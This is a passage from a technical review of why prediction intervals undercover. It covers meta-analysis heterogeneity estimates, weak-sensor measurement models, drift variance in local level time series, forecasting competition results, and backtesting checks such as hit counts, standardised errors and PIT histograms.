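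Partlett and Riley also tried several corrections to the standard error of the mean. These don't correct the error in τ̂², and none of them reliably restored coverage. When one study was ten times larger than the rest, one corrected interval had only 78% coverage. The Kenward–Roger correction covered too much in the same setting, and its intervals could be too wide to be useful. For the baseline difference in blood pressure between the two arms of seven trials, it gave an interval of −41 to 41, while the standard interval was −0.9 to 1.0.

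The noise variances in these simulations were themselves estimates, which could have caused part of the shortfall. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018) reports one set of simulations that used the true noise variances in the formulas. The standard interval still fell short, covering only about 90% with three to 25 studies.

### Drawing the between-study variance at random

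The replacement that Nagashima and colleagues propose treats τ² as uncertain, much as a Bayesian analysis does, but without a prior. It uses the exact distribution of Q:

1. For each candidate value of τ², calculate the probability that Q would be larger than the observed Q. This probability rises with τ².
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and take the τ² at which the probability equals it. If the number is below the probability at τ² = 0, take zero.
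3. Recalculate the weighted mean with this τ², then add a random error for the mean and a random deviation with variance τ².
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

For the 14 studies, the probability at τ² = 0 is 0.21, so about a fifth of the draws have no between-study variance. The resulting interval, −0.13 to 0.85, is 29% wider than the standard one and almost identical to the Bayesian interval with the flat prior.

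In the simulations with known noise variances, this bootstrap interval covered close to 95% in nearly every setting. Its worst coverage was 93.6%, with three studies and the smallest τ², where the standard interval covered 91.1%. The extra width can change a conclusion. For 22 trials of antidepressants for fibromyalgia pain, the standard interval ran from −0.84 to −0.02 and contained only beneficial effects, while the bootstrap interval ran from −0.89 to 0.02 and included zero.

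Two newer methods also account for uncertainty in τ². Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, report that their intervals typically reach nominal coverage with more than three studies, while versions that ignore this uncertainty typically do not. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* draws τ² as the bootstrap method does but draws the mean differently. In its simulations with four to 20 studies, coverage was generally at least as high as the bootstrap's, but the intervals were slightly wider and overcovered somewhat when τ² was small. For the stroke trials, the new interval is 0.20 to 0.77, about 50% wider than the standard one on the logarithmic scale.

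### One meta-analysis at a time

These coverage figures are averages over many simulated meta-analyses. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) instead measured the share of true effects that each interval covered, in 3,024 scenarios with 3 to 100 studies.

In one scenario with 30 studies and τ² equal to half the noise variance, many of the standard intervals covered about 40% of the true effects. These intervals come from the samples in which τ̂² is zero. Their half-width is 2.05σ/√30, or 0.53τ, and a normal distribution has 40% of its probability within 0.53 standard deviations of its mean.

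The bootstrap intervals covered the right share of true effects on average, but individual intervals rarely did. With five studies and τ² at 2.5 times the noise variance, 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of true effects, and a few that covered only 20% to 60% brought the average down to 95%. Mátrai and colleagues conclude that readers should not assume that a single published interval contains 95% of true effects unless the number of studies is very large.

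Skewed or two-peaked distributions of true effects changed average coverage little. The choice of software can matter more, because only one of the common meta-analysis programs checked offered the bootstrap, and some programs use the normal quantile instead of t. Intervals based on the normal quantile had very low average coverage when τ² was small.

### Outcomes seen only through a sensor

The same subtraction is harder when the instrument responds only weakly to the quantity of interest. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) considers cheap air-quality sensors that analysts calibrate against an accurate reference instrument in one place or period and then use alone in another, where pollution levels may have a different mean and variance.

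Write Z for a sensor reading and Y for the true outcome, with

Z = λY + ε

where λ is the loading, the change in the reading for each unit of Y, and ε is noise with variance σ². If Y has mean μ and variance τ², the readings have mean λμ and variance λ²τ² + σ². The analyst knows λ and σ² and recovers the other two:

μ̂ = Z̄/λ, τ̂² = (S² − σ²)/λ²

Here Z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the readings. The prediction for a new Y starts from μ̂ and moves towards the value implied by its sensor reading. A weaker sensor makes this adjustment smaller and brings the prediction variance closer to τ̂².

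In Choi's example, λ is 0.25, σ² and τ² are both 1, and the analyst has 2,000 readings. The nominal level is 90%, and calibration data from the original setting are unlimited.

| Estimated from the sensor readings | Coverage at nominal 90% |
|---|---|
| Nothing, both μ and τ² known | 90.0% |
| μ only | 89.9% |
| μ and τ² | 83.9% |

Sampling error explains the difference. The readings have a variance of 1.0625, and with 2,000 readings the estimate of that variance has a standard deviation of 0.034, or about 3%. But the true outcomes contribute only 0.0625 of the variance. Estimating τ² requires dividing by λ², which is also 0.0625. This multiplies the error by 16, so τ̂² has a standard deviation of 0.54 around a true value of 1. Estimating the mean requires dividing only by λ, which multiplies its error by four, from 0.023 to 0.092.

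If τ̂² is one standard deviation too low, at 0.46, the interval's coverage is 74%. If τ̂² is one standard deviation too high, coverage is 95%, so underestimates reduce coverage more than overestimates raise it. Choi also sets a lower bound of 0.05 on τ̂² to keep it positive. The estimate hits that bound in 3.8% of samples, and coverage in those samples is only 29%. Using an unbiased S² raises average coverage only to 84.1%.

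For a weak sensor, each reading's information about the mean falls with the square of the loading λ, and its information about the variance falls with λ⁴. Halving the loading therefore requires about four times as many readings for the same accuracy in μ̂ and about 16 times as many for τ̂². By Choi's large-sample formula, reducing the loss of coverage to one percentage point in this example would take roughly 10,000 readings.

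More calibration data from the original setting does not help. Choi set the interval widths by conformal prediction on data with known outcomes. Raising the number of these observations from 1,500 to 96,000 moved coverage from 83.6% to 83.8%.

### What a fixed noise variance settles

With one result per study, the data determine only the sum σ² + τ², so any split of it fits equally well. A noise variance from an outside source lets the analyst separate the two, but any error in it causes an equal and opposite error in τ̂². Setting the noise variance too high therefore narrows the interval, because τ̂² is then too low, whereas in other settings it widens the interval. If τ² is a tenth of σ² and the analyst sets σ² 10% too high, subtracting it from the estimated sum gives zero on average. If σ² is set 10% too low, τ̂² is on average twice its true value.

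With a weak sensor, much smaller errors in the noise variance matter. In Choi's example, setting it 3% too high lowers coverage from 90% to 77%, however many readings the analyst collects. That is a bigger loss than the one from estimating τ² with 2,000 readings.

Meta-analysts usually take the noise variances from the studies themselves and then assume they are fixed and known, as *A re-evaluation of the ‘quantile approximation method’ for random effects meta-analysis* notes. According to *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta‐analysis*, this assumption lacks justification and underlies the documented shortcomings of the DerSimonian–Laird method.

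Errors in the variance estimates do not cancel, even when each estimate is unbiased. If the true noise variances are equal and there are many studies, the formula in effect subtracts the harmonic mean of the estimates, which is lower than their ordinary average. For estimates with 29 degrees of freedom, this makes τ̂² too high by about 7% of σ². The excess hardly matters if τ² is as large as σ², but if τ² is a tenth of σ², τ̂² is about 70% too high and the intervals are too wide.

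The noise process can also change. Choi tested the sensor method on 347 days of carbon monoxide measurements with five sensors. After calibration in spring, nominal 90% intervals covered 71% in autumn, less than the 75% without adjustment, and 49% the following spring. Calibrating on reference measurements from the new period raised coverage to 90% in autumn and 89% the following spring. The dataset's documentation reports sensor drift, but Choi notes that the results do not show whether the low coverage came from changes in the sensors or from other causes, such as a wrong model.

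Even a correct noise variance reduces undercoverage much more for some predictions than for others. Suppose ten studies have τ² equal to σ², and τ̂² comes out as zero. The interval for the true effect in a new study then covers 49%. The interval for the reported result of a new study of the same size adds σ² to the variance and covers 90%, because the known noise makes up almost half of the prediction error variance.

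To predict the true effect, the analyst also needs outside information about τ². With the same ten studies, an interval that uses a fixed τ² and the normal quantile has the same 88% coverage as the standard interval even if the fixed value is 39% too low. Earlier meta-analyses of similar treatments might supply such a value.

Setting a lower bound on the estimate of τ² can also help. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* includes an estimator that uses 0.01 whenever the subtraction gives zero or less. In one of Choi's calculations, with 100 readings, a loading of 0.5 and a true τ² of 1, a lower bound of 0.99 gave 91% coverage at a nominal 90%. But an analyst who knew τ² precisely enough to set that bound would have little reason to estimate it.

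## Time series forecasts and the variance of drift

Meta-analysts need one variance for noise and another for real differences between studies. Forecasters usually need two as well, because the quantity they measure changes while they measure it. The simplest model with both variances is the drift-plus-noise model, which econometricians call the local level model:

y_t = μ_t + ε_t, where ε_t has variance σ²

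μ_t = μ_{t−1} + η_t, where η_t has variance qσ²

Each reading y_t is the true level μ_t plus measurement noise ε_t. The level follows a random walk, so each step adds an independent random change η_t, which has mean zero and whose variance is called the drift variance. The drift variance divided by the noise variance is q, which Shephard (1993) calls the signal-to-noise ratio in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1) and a Local Level*. If q is zero, the level never moves and the readings are repeated measurements of one quantity.

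### How the forecast error grows with the horizon

The error in a forecast h steps ahead has variance

P + h·qσ² + σ²

P is the variance of the error in the estimated current level, h·qσ² is the variance of the drift still to come, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the future reading. The best estimate of the current level is a weighted average of all the readings. The newest reading gets weight K, and each earlier one gets 1 − K times the weight of the reading after it. In a long series, P equals Kσ², and K solves K²/(1 − K) = q. Exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method, uses the same weights.

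Suppose the noise standard deviation is 1 and the drift standard deviation is 0.3, so q is 0.09 and K is 0.26. Twelve steps ahead, the variance is 0.26 + 1.08 + 1 = 2.34, and the 95% interval is the forecast ± 3.00. If the analyst leaves out the drift term, the variance is 1.26 at every horizon and the interval is ± 2.20.

| Steps ahead | Correct half-width of the 95% interval | Coverage without the drift term |
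|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 94% |
| 4 | 2.49 | 92% |
| 12 | 3.00 | 85% |
| 24 | 3.62 | 77% |
| 48 | 4.63 | 65% |

Testing one-step forecasts would hardly reveal the mistake, and replicate measurements would not reveal it at all, because readings taken at the same moment share the same level.

Setting the drift variance to zero throughout the model lowers coverage more, because the forecast becomes the plain average of all the readings, however old. With the noise variance fixed at its true value, a nominal 95% interval 12 steps ahead covers 78% after 20 readings, 71% after 50 and 62% after 100. Coverage falls as the series grows because the average includes older readings. If the analyst estimates the noise variance instead, the estimate includes some of the past drift, which widens the interval.

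### Why the estimated drift variance is often exactly zero

Analysts rarely set the drift variance to zero on purpose, but maximum likelihood often does so. The reason is visible in the changes between neighbouring readings:

y_t − y_{t−1} = η_t + ε_t − ε_{t−1}

Each noise value is added to one change and subtracted from the next, so neighbouring changes have a correlation of −1/(2 + q). This is −0.5 without drift and −0.478 in the example. With 50 readings, the sample correlation typically differs from the true one by about 0.1, so it often falls below −0.5, which no drift variance of zero or more can produce. The best fit would then be a negative variance, as Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a guide for users of a statistics package, points out. Maximum likelihood does not allow negative variances, so it gives an estimate of zero.

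The full likelihood also uses correlations between more distant changes, which makes the collapse less frequent but does not prevent it. Shephard's analysis shows why. The changes follow a moving average, in which each change is a new random term plus θ times the previous random term. The likelihood is the same for θ as for 1/θ, so its slope is always zero at θ = −1, which corresponds to zero drift. In some samples the likelihood is also highest there, so the estimated drift is zero.

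If the true drift variance is zero, the estimate is correctly exactly zero in about 66% of long series. A zero estimate is harmful when the drift is small but real. *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) describes this case with a single number λ, the length of the series times the drift standard deviation divided by the noise standard deviation. The table gives the probability that each method estimates the drift variance as exactly zero. Its second column gives the number of readings that corresponds to each λ at the example's ratio of 0.3. The probabilities come from simulated series of 500 readings, so they are approximate for short series.

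| λ | Readings if drift SD is 0.3 of noise SD | Profile likelihood | Marginal likelihood | Stock and Watson's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 81% | 47% | 35% |
| 6 | 20 | 56% | 28% | 19% |
| 9 | 30 | 37% | 17% | 12% |
| 12 | 40 | 24% | 9% | 6% |
| 30 | 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The two likelihoods differ only in how they treat the unknown starting level. The profile likelihood uses the best-fitting level, while the marginal likelihood averages over all possible levels. The choice is like dividing by n or n − 1 when estimating a variance, but here it can double the risk of a zero estimate. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component in the Local Level*, had already found that the estimator's behaviour depends crucially on this choice.

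Samples with a zero estimate tend to be those in which the level happened to move little. The next steps of a random walk are independent of the past ones, so in the example the next 12 steps still add 1.08 to the variance.

Error in the estimated drift variance matters less when the estimate is not zero. With 100 readings in the example, an estimate one standard error too low puts the drift standard deviation at about 0.21 of the noise standard deviation, and coverage 12 steps ahead is 92%. An estimate one standard error too high puts it at about 0.40, and coverage is 97%.

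Stock and Watson's estimator avoids some of the collapse by working backwards from a test of whether the level is constant. The median value of the test statistic rises with λ. The estimator picks the λ for which the observed value would be the median, so in large samples it is too low no more than half the time. By comparison, when λ is 5, the profile estimate is below the true value in 77% of samples and the marginal estimate in 64%. But Stock and Watson's estimator has a longer tail of overestimates and is less efficient when drift is large. At λ = 20, it needs about 2.5 times as many observations as marginal likelihood to get within 50% of the truth equally often.

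### Three sizes of drift in US growth

Stock and Watson applied these methods to quarterly growth in US output per person from 1947 to 1995, measured in percent per year. In their model the level is the trend growth rate and the noise is correlated from quarter to quarter, but the model is otherwise the same. None of their tests rejected a constant trend at the 10% level, yet most of their estimates of the drift were above zero.

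The table shows two maximum likelihood estimates and two fits with the ratio fixed in advance. Stock and Watson took the fixed values from their largest point estimate and from the upper end of its 90% confidence interval, which starts at zero. The last column is the drift standard deviation times √40, because a decade has 40 quarters.

| Drift SD per quarter | Source | Trend growth, 1950s | Trend growth, 1990–95 | SD of the change in trend over ten years |
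|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Profile likelihood | 1.80% | 1.80% | 0 |
| 0.04 | Marginal likelihood | 1.91% | 1.68% | 0.25 points |
| 0.13 | Fixed, largest point estimate | 2.25% | 1.36% | 0.82 points |
| 0.62 | Fixed, upper confidence limit | 2.27% | 1.04% | 3.9 points |

If the drift is zero, trend growth never slowed, and a forecast of the trend is as certain for 2050 as for 1996. If the drift has a standard deviation of 0.13 points a quarter, future drift alone adds ± 1.6 points to a 95% interval for the trend ten years ahead. The data rule out neither value. The choice hardly matters for forecasting a single quarter's growth, because the noise has a standard deviation of about four points, compared with 0.8 for ten years of drift. As in meta-analyses that predict a true effect, a wrong variance does the most harm when the predicted quantity excludes the noise.

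### Fixing the ratio in advance

If the analyst fixes q before fitting, the drift variance cannot collapse to zero. Many forecasters do this implicitly, since choosing a smoothing weight K also fixes q. A weight of 0.2, for example, implies a drift standard deviation 0.22 times that of the noise.

The analyst usually still estimates the overall scale from the one-step forecast errors, which partly compensates for a wrong ratio. The next table gives coverage for the example, where the true ratio of standard deviations is 0.3 and the series is long enough for the scale estimate to settle.

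| Fixed ratio of drift SD to noise SD | Coverage 1 step ahead | 12 steps ahead | 48 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 95% | 89% | 76% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| 0.3 (true) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

One-step coverage is right whatever the ratio of drift variance to noise variance, so only a test at the horizon that matters can detect a bad choice of ratio. Using half the true ratio lowers coverage by five percentage points at 12 steps. Treating the level as constant lowers it much more, so in a short series a rough guess at the ratio may be safer than an estimate.

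Central banks use a related model to estimate the natural rate of interest, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, and they set one variance ratio by a version of Stock and Watson's method. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate* reports that a widely used implementation applies the method to a misspecified model. On simulated data with a true ratio of zero, this implementation gave estimates that were far too large. Correcting the error made the estimated ratio much smaller and statistically insignificant. The ratio controls how steep a downward trend the model finds, so getting it wrong changes the central estimate as well as the interval.

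Fixing only the noise variance is riskier than fixing the ratio q. The variance of the changes between neighbouring readings is qσ² + 2σ², or 2.09 in the example. An analyst who knows σ² could subtract 2σ² to get the drift variance. If the fixed noise variance is 5% too high, the result is negative and the drift drops out of the model. If it is 10% too low, the drift variance is estimated at 0.29, more than three times its true value, and nominal 95% intervals 12 steps ahead cover 99%. As with the sensor and the meta-analyses, too high a noise variance makes the interval too narrow. Maximum likelihood is less sensitive to this error because it also uses the correlations between successive changes.

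### Coverage in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions test methods on the later values of many real series, which the organisers withhold from entrants. The M-Competition of 1982 used 1,001 series from business, economics and demography. In *Confidence Intervals* (1987), Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues compared intervals with outcomes for all 1,001 series. About the expected share of observations fell outside the limits when the models were being fitted, but far more did in forecasting, for most series, horizons and methods.

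Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, measured undercoverage for exponential smoothing. Nominal 95% intervals covered 86.2% of outcomes one step ahead, 74.4% at 18 steps and 78.2% overall. An omitted drift term cannot explain this, because Gardner estimated the variance separately for each horizon from the fitted model's errors on past data, and that variance includes any drift that occurred.

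Gardner then tried much wider limits based on Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the share of outcomes beyond a given number of standard deviations for any distribution. Its 95% limits are 4.47 standard deviations from the forecast, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution. The four sets of limits show how the actual errors were distributed.

| Limits, in estimated standard deviations | Coverage if errors were normal with that SD | Actual coverage, 1,001 series |
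|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 90% | 72.7% |
| 1.96 | 95% | 78.2% |
| 3.16 | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| 4.47 | over 99.99% | 96.4% |

The errors had heavy tails as well as a larger spread. If they had been normal and the standard deviation had simply been too small, coverage of 78.2% would imply a width ratio of 0.63, and the widest limits would have covered 99.5% instead of 96.4%. Recht (2026), a critic of standard intervals, remarks in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* that a good engineer would just double the error bars. On these series, doubling the normal 95% limits would have given between 91.8% and 96.4% coverage.

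Later tests of exponential smoothing gave similar results. Rob Hyndman and colleagues measured coverage on held-out data in 2002, and Hyndman writes in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, that nominal 95% intervals may cover only 71% to 87% of the held-out values.

The M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000 series and asked entrants for 95% intervals. According to the organisers' page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, the ranking used a scaled interval score, which penalises both width and misses, and the organisers also reported the gap between each method's coverage and 95%. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, measured the coverage of nominal 80% intervals on 1,000 of the monthly series, 18 months ahead. Coverage was 78.4% for automatic exponential smoothing, 77.9% for automatic ARIMA, which models each value through past values and past errors, and 72.3% for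 the theta method, a simple combination of trend and smoothing.

These shortfalls are smaller than in the 1980s, partly because the series were longer. The M4 sample had a median of 281 observations for fitting, compared with an average of 68 for the monthly series in Gardner's main sample. The two tests also used different nominal levels, and heavy tails reduce coverage more at 95% than at 80%.

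### Separating the causes

Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of forecast error. They are random errors, errors in the parameter estimates, the choice of settings such as the number of past values in the model, doubt about whether the model suited the past, and doubt about whether it will suit the future. Standard intervals usually count only the random errors.

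Gardner's results give a rough idea of how much each source contributes. In a sample of 111 series, nominal 95% intervals covered 57% of outcomes when the model was fitted to fewer than 20 observations, and between 76% and 81% at every greater length, including more than 60 observations. If estimation error were the main cause of undercoverage, coverage would have kept rising with length.

Seasonal models fit up to 12 extra parameters, one per month, which should lower coverage further. Coverage was 79.2% for nonseasonal series, but these include 20 short annual series where it was only 63.3%. Without those, nonseasonal coverage was 84%, compared with 78% for seasonal series. For a nonseasonal model of this type, with about five parameters and 50 observations, the regression formula gives 92% coverage when the variance is uncorrected and the interval omits the parameter term. By this estimate,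 fitting accounts for about three of the eleven points by which nonseasonal coverage fell short of 95%. Wrong models and changes in the series probably account for most of the rest.

A forecast interval can have the wrong width even when the noise and drift variances are right, if the model is wrong. In a random walk, the variance of future drift grows without limit, but if the level tends to return to a long-run value, that variance levels off. If the level follows a random walk but the analyst assumes that each year it moves a tenth of the way back to a long-run value, the standard deviation of the drift fifteen years ahead is 58% of the correct one, and a 95% interval for the level covers the true level 74% of the time.

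Data often cannot settle which model is right. The United Nations forecasts fertility with a model that pulls low-fertility countries back towards a long-term level. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) examined 55 countries and territories whose fertility rate had dropped under 1.5 children per woman by 2006. Forty of these countries then recovered by 0.2 or more from their low, which suggests a return towards a long-term level, but 32 of the forty have since dropped under 1.5 again.

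Combining models can make a forecast less dependent on any one model. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) selects and weights models for each series based on features of its past. Its intervals and central forecasts beat a wide range of benchmarks on M4 series. But even a good combination assumes that the future resembles the past.

Changes after the forecast date are the hardest cause of undercoverage to allow for. Gardner shows a quarterly series whose trend reversed just after the first 56 values, which were used to fit the model. The normal 95% intervals contained three of the next eight values, while the Chebyshev intervals contained all eight. The variance estimate was correct for the past data, and no better estimate from the same data would have helped.

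### A pretrained model against classical methods

A change within the fitted data has the opposite effect. Ebrahim and colleagues showed this in October 2026 in a comparison of classical methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google released that August. Google trained it on more than a trillion data points from many series, and it forecasts a new series without further fitting. It does not estimate a noise variance for the series. It outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so its widest interval is 80%.

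They simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 observations for fitting and 12 to predict. Because they generated the series themselves, none could have been in the network's training data. The table gives coverage for five of the processes, averaged over all lengths.

| Simulated process | Automatic ARIMA, nominal 80% | Automatic exponential smoothing, nominal 80% | TimesFM-3, nominal 80% |
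|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuates around a fixed mean | 77.7% | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| Fluctuates around a fixed mean, with noise variance that changes over time | 76.0% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| Random walk with a steady trend and correlated steps | 70.6% | 61.8% | 70.4% |
| Slowly changing level, trend and seasons | 72.4% | 68.6% | 81.8% |
| Drift plus noise, with one sudden jump | 98.6% | 98.7% | 85.9% |

An exponential smoothing model generated the fourth process, yet exponential smoothing intervals had only 68.6% coverage. Part of the shortfall comes from the shortest series, which had only two seasonal cycles. The automatic procedure never chose a seasonal model for those series. ARIMA was the right family for the random walk with a trend, but coverage for both ARIMA and TimesFM-3 was about ten points below nominal.

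The last process is the drift-plus-noise model with a break, with a noise standard deviation of 2 and a drift standard deviation of 0.5. The level jumps by 20 seven tenths of the way through the fitted data. At individual lengths, nominal 80% intervals from the classical methods covered between 96.6% and 99.9%, because the jump inflated their estimated variances.

The true drift variance is 0.25 per step, but with 96 readings, a single jump of 20 raises the average squared change in level to about 4.5. A model that treats the jump as ordinary drift would then produce 12-step intervals about 2.6 times as wide as necessary. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% on these series, were about half as wide as the classical ones, and had the best interval score at every length. Ebrahim and colleagues cannot say why, because they have no way to inspect what the network learned.

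TimesFM-3 was less reliable on the M4 sample, where its 80% intervals covered 76.1% of outcomes, a smaller share than those of ARIMA or exponential smoothing. In a second simulation with forecasts up to 48 steps ahead, its coverage fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over the last 24, while ARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

The comparison also included forecasts of 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, based on the preceding 20 years of data. The 80% intervals covered 91.3% of outcomes for ARIMA, 90.8% for exponential smoothing and 83.8% for TimesFM-3. The fitted data include the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, which may have inflated the variance estimates of the two classical methods, as the simulated jump did.

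A forecaster could avoid such inflation by fixing both variances at values from a calm period. For the simulated series, intervals based on the true variances would cover 80% of readings unless the level jumped again. If it jumped by 20, almost all of the next readings would fall outside the intervals until the forecaster updated the level or widened the intervals in response to the misses.

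## Checking coverage on held-out data

A forecaster needs to count how often intervals miss on held-out data before widening them in response. The cause of the misses also matters, because an underestimated noise variance, a biased prediction and noise that changes from day to day need different fixes. One simulated data set can show what each check finds.

An instrument takes ten readings a day for 60 days. Each reading is a linear function of many inputs plus normal noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 on quiet days and 3 on noisy days. The two kinds of day are equally common and come in random order, so the noise variance averages 5. An analyst who doesn't know there are two kinds of day uses maximum likelihood to fit a linear model with 115 coefficients and a single noise variance to the 400 readings from the first 40 days. They hold out the 200 readings from the last 20 days.

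By the least squares formulas, the fitted noise variance averages 3.56. The held-out errors have a variance of 3.02 on quiet days, 11.02 on noisy days, and 7.02 overall. Parameter uncertainty accounts for 2.02 of the overall variance, but the analyst's plug-in interval, the prediction ± 3.7, omits it. The figures below are averages for this design, with counts rounded to whole readings.

### Counting the hits

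Of the first 20 held-out readings, 17 fall inside their nominal 95% intervals, as do 170 of all 200. Both shares are 85%, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence of undercoverage. If true coverage is 95% and the readings are independent, the number inside their intervals follows a binomial distribution. The probability of 17 or fewer out of 20 is then about 7.5%, while the probability of 170 or fewer out of 200 is less than one in ten million.

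The table shows how much we can learn about coverage from the number of hits. The test in the last three columns rejects 95% coverage when the observed number of hits or fewer would occur at most 5% of the time if coverage were 95%.

| Held-out readings | Standard error of measured coverage, if true coverage is 95% | Test rejects at or below | Chance of detecting 90% coverage | Chance of detecting 85% coverage |
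|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 points | 16 hits | 13% | 35% |
| 50 | 3.1 points | 44 hits | 38% | 78% |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 90 hits | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 184 hits | 86% | over 99% |

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a version that also detects overcoverage. With m misses among n observations, an intended miss rate p and an observed rate p̂ = m/n, the statistic is

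LR = 2[m log(p̂/p) + (n − m) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))]

The likelihood-ratio statistic for testing whether 95% intervals miss 5% of the time exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples if the observations are independent and the true miss rate is 5%. It is 2.8 when 17 of 20 held-out observations fall inside their intervals and 28.1 when 170 of 200 do.

Kupiec wrote for banks, which set a limit that their daily trading loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), bank supervisors count the days above the limit over about 250 trading days. Up to four such days raise no concern, five to nine raise questions, and ten or more almost certainly indicate a faulty model. An accurate model still has five or more such days 10.8% of the time, and a model whose limit covers only 97% of days has four or fewer 12.8% of the time.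 The Committee used three zones because no single threshold makes it rare both to reject an accurate model and to accept a faulty one.

*Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes* (2024) warns that if the interval is for the noise-free value, a lot of measurement error in the test data will make even a correct interval appear to undercover.

### Correlated test points

The binomial calculation assumes that misses are independent. In the simulated data, readings from the same day share a noise level, so a miss makes other misses that day more likely. If each day has m readings and the misses of any two of them have correlation ρ, then n readings carry about as much information about coverage as

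n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is 0.106, so the 200 readings are worth about 100. The standard error of the measured 85% rises from 2.5 to 3.5 points, which still leaves 95% almost three standard errors away. If the 200 readings came from two days with 100 readings each, they would be worth only about 17.

The analyst can also get 3.5 points without knowing ρ, by dividing the standard deviation of the 20 daily miss rates by √20.

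Overlapping forecasts cause the same problem. The errors of 12-month-ahead forecasts made in neighbouring months come mostly from the same shocks. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, note that even ideal k-step-ahead forecasts can have dependent results up to k − 1 steps apart.

### Standardised errors

A count treats a near miss and an enormous one alike. The standardised error keeps the size:

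z = (y* − f̂(x)) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation the interval uses. If the predictive distributions are right, the standardised errors have mean 0 and variance 1. Particle physicists call these errors pulls, and Haußmann and colleagues recommend checking their centre, width and shape.

In the simulated data, the standardised errors on the held-out points have a mean close to 0 and a variance of 1.97. The predictions are therefore centred correctly, but their standard deviation should be about 1.40 times as large. For normal errors, intervals that are too narrow by this factor have 84% coverage, close to the 85% counted. On the training data the variance of the standardised errors is exactly 1, because the maximum likelihood noise variance is the average squared residual. A large gap between the training and held-out variances is typical of a model that has fitted part of the noise.

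Checking the variance of the standardized errors can reveal undercoverage with fewer observations than counting how many readings fall inside their intervals. With 20 independent readings and correct 95% intervals, a variance of 1.97 or more would occur only about 0.6% of the time, compared with 7.5% for 17 or fewer readings inside their intervals. But the 0.6% figure assumes normal errors, and a single extreme error can dominate a variance, so the count is still needed.

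If the predictions were all too low by the same amount, the mean of the standardised errors would be positive. Widening the intervals would raise coverage, but shifting them up would do so without making them wider.

### PIT histograms

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an observation is the probability that the predictive distribution assigns to values at or below it. For a normal predictive distribution, it is Φ(z). If the predictions are calibrated, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. The table gives expected counts for 200 observations in ten equal bins. The last two rows show other faults for comparison.

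| Predictions | Lowest bin | Two middle bins | Highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 | Flat |
| Simulated data, intervals too narrow | 31 | 17 and 17 | 31 | U |
| Standard deviation twice the true one | 1 | 39 and 39 | 1 | Hump |
| Half a standard deviation too low | 7 | 17 and 19 | 43 | Slope |

If the predictions are too high, the slope is reversed. A U-shape usually means the intervals are too narrow, but it can also appear when half the predictions are much too high and the other half much too low.

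Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate, and *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, advises using more bins as the test set grows. The number of bins also affects formal tests. Pearson's test adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. For the simulated data in ten equal bins it gives 15.2, below the 5% threshold of 16.9, even though the hit count is overwhelming evidence of undercoverage. Most of the excess lies in the outer 2.5% at each end, and bins 10% wide average it with values closer to the center.

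Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, suggests placing the cuts around the quantiles that matter. With cuts at 2.5%, 50% and 97.5%, the four counts are 15, 85, 85 and 15, and the expected counts are 5, 95, 95 and 5. The statistic is 42, against a threshold of 7.8. The Anderson–Darling test, one of several in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), needs no bins and gives extra weight to departures near 0 and 1.

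### Coverage at several nominal levels

The same predictive distributions also give 50% and 99% intervals. The last column below shows the coverage we would expect if the errors were normal and the standard deviation were too small by a constant factor of 1.40.

| Nominal level | Coverage in the simulated data | Coverage if only the width were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.7% | 36.9% |
| 80% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
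| 90% | 78.8% | 75.9% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 83.7% |
| 99% | 92.6% | 93.3% |

The simulated data have more small errors and more very large ones than a normal distribution with the same variance, as a mixture of quiet and noisy days would. With 200 readings, the standard error of the measured coverage at the 50% level is about 3.5 percentage points, so the pattern is only suggestive. Multiplying every standard deviation by 1.40 would give 55% coverage at the 50% level but only 98% at the 99% level.

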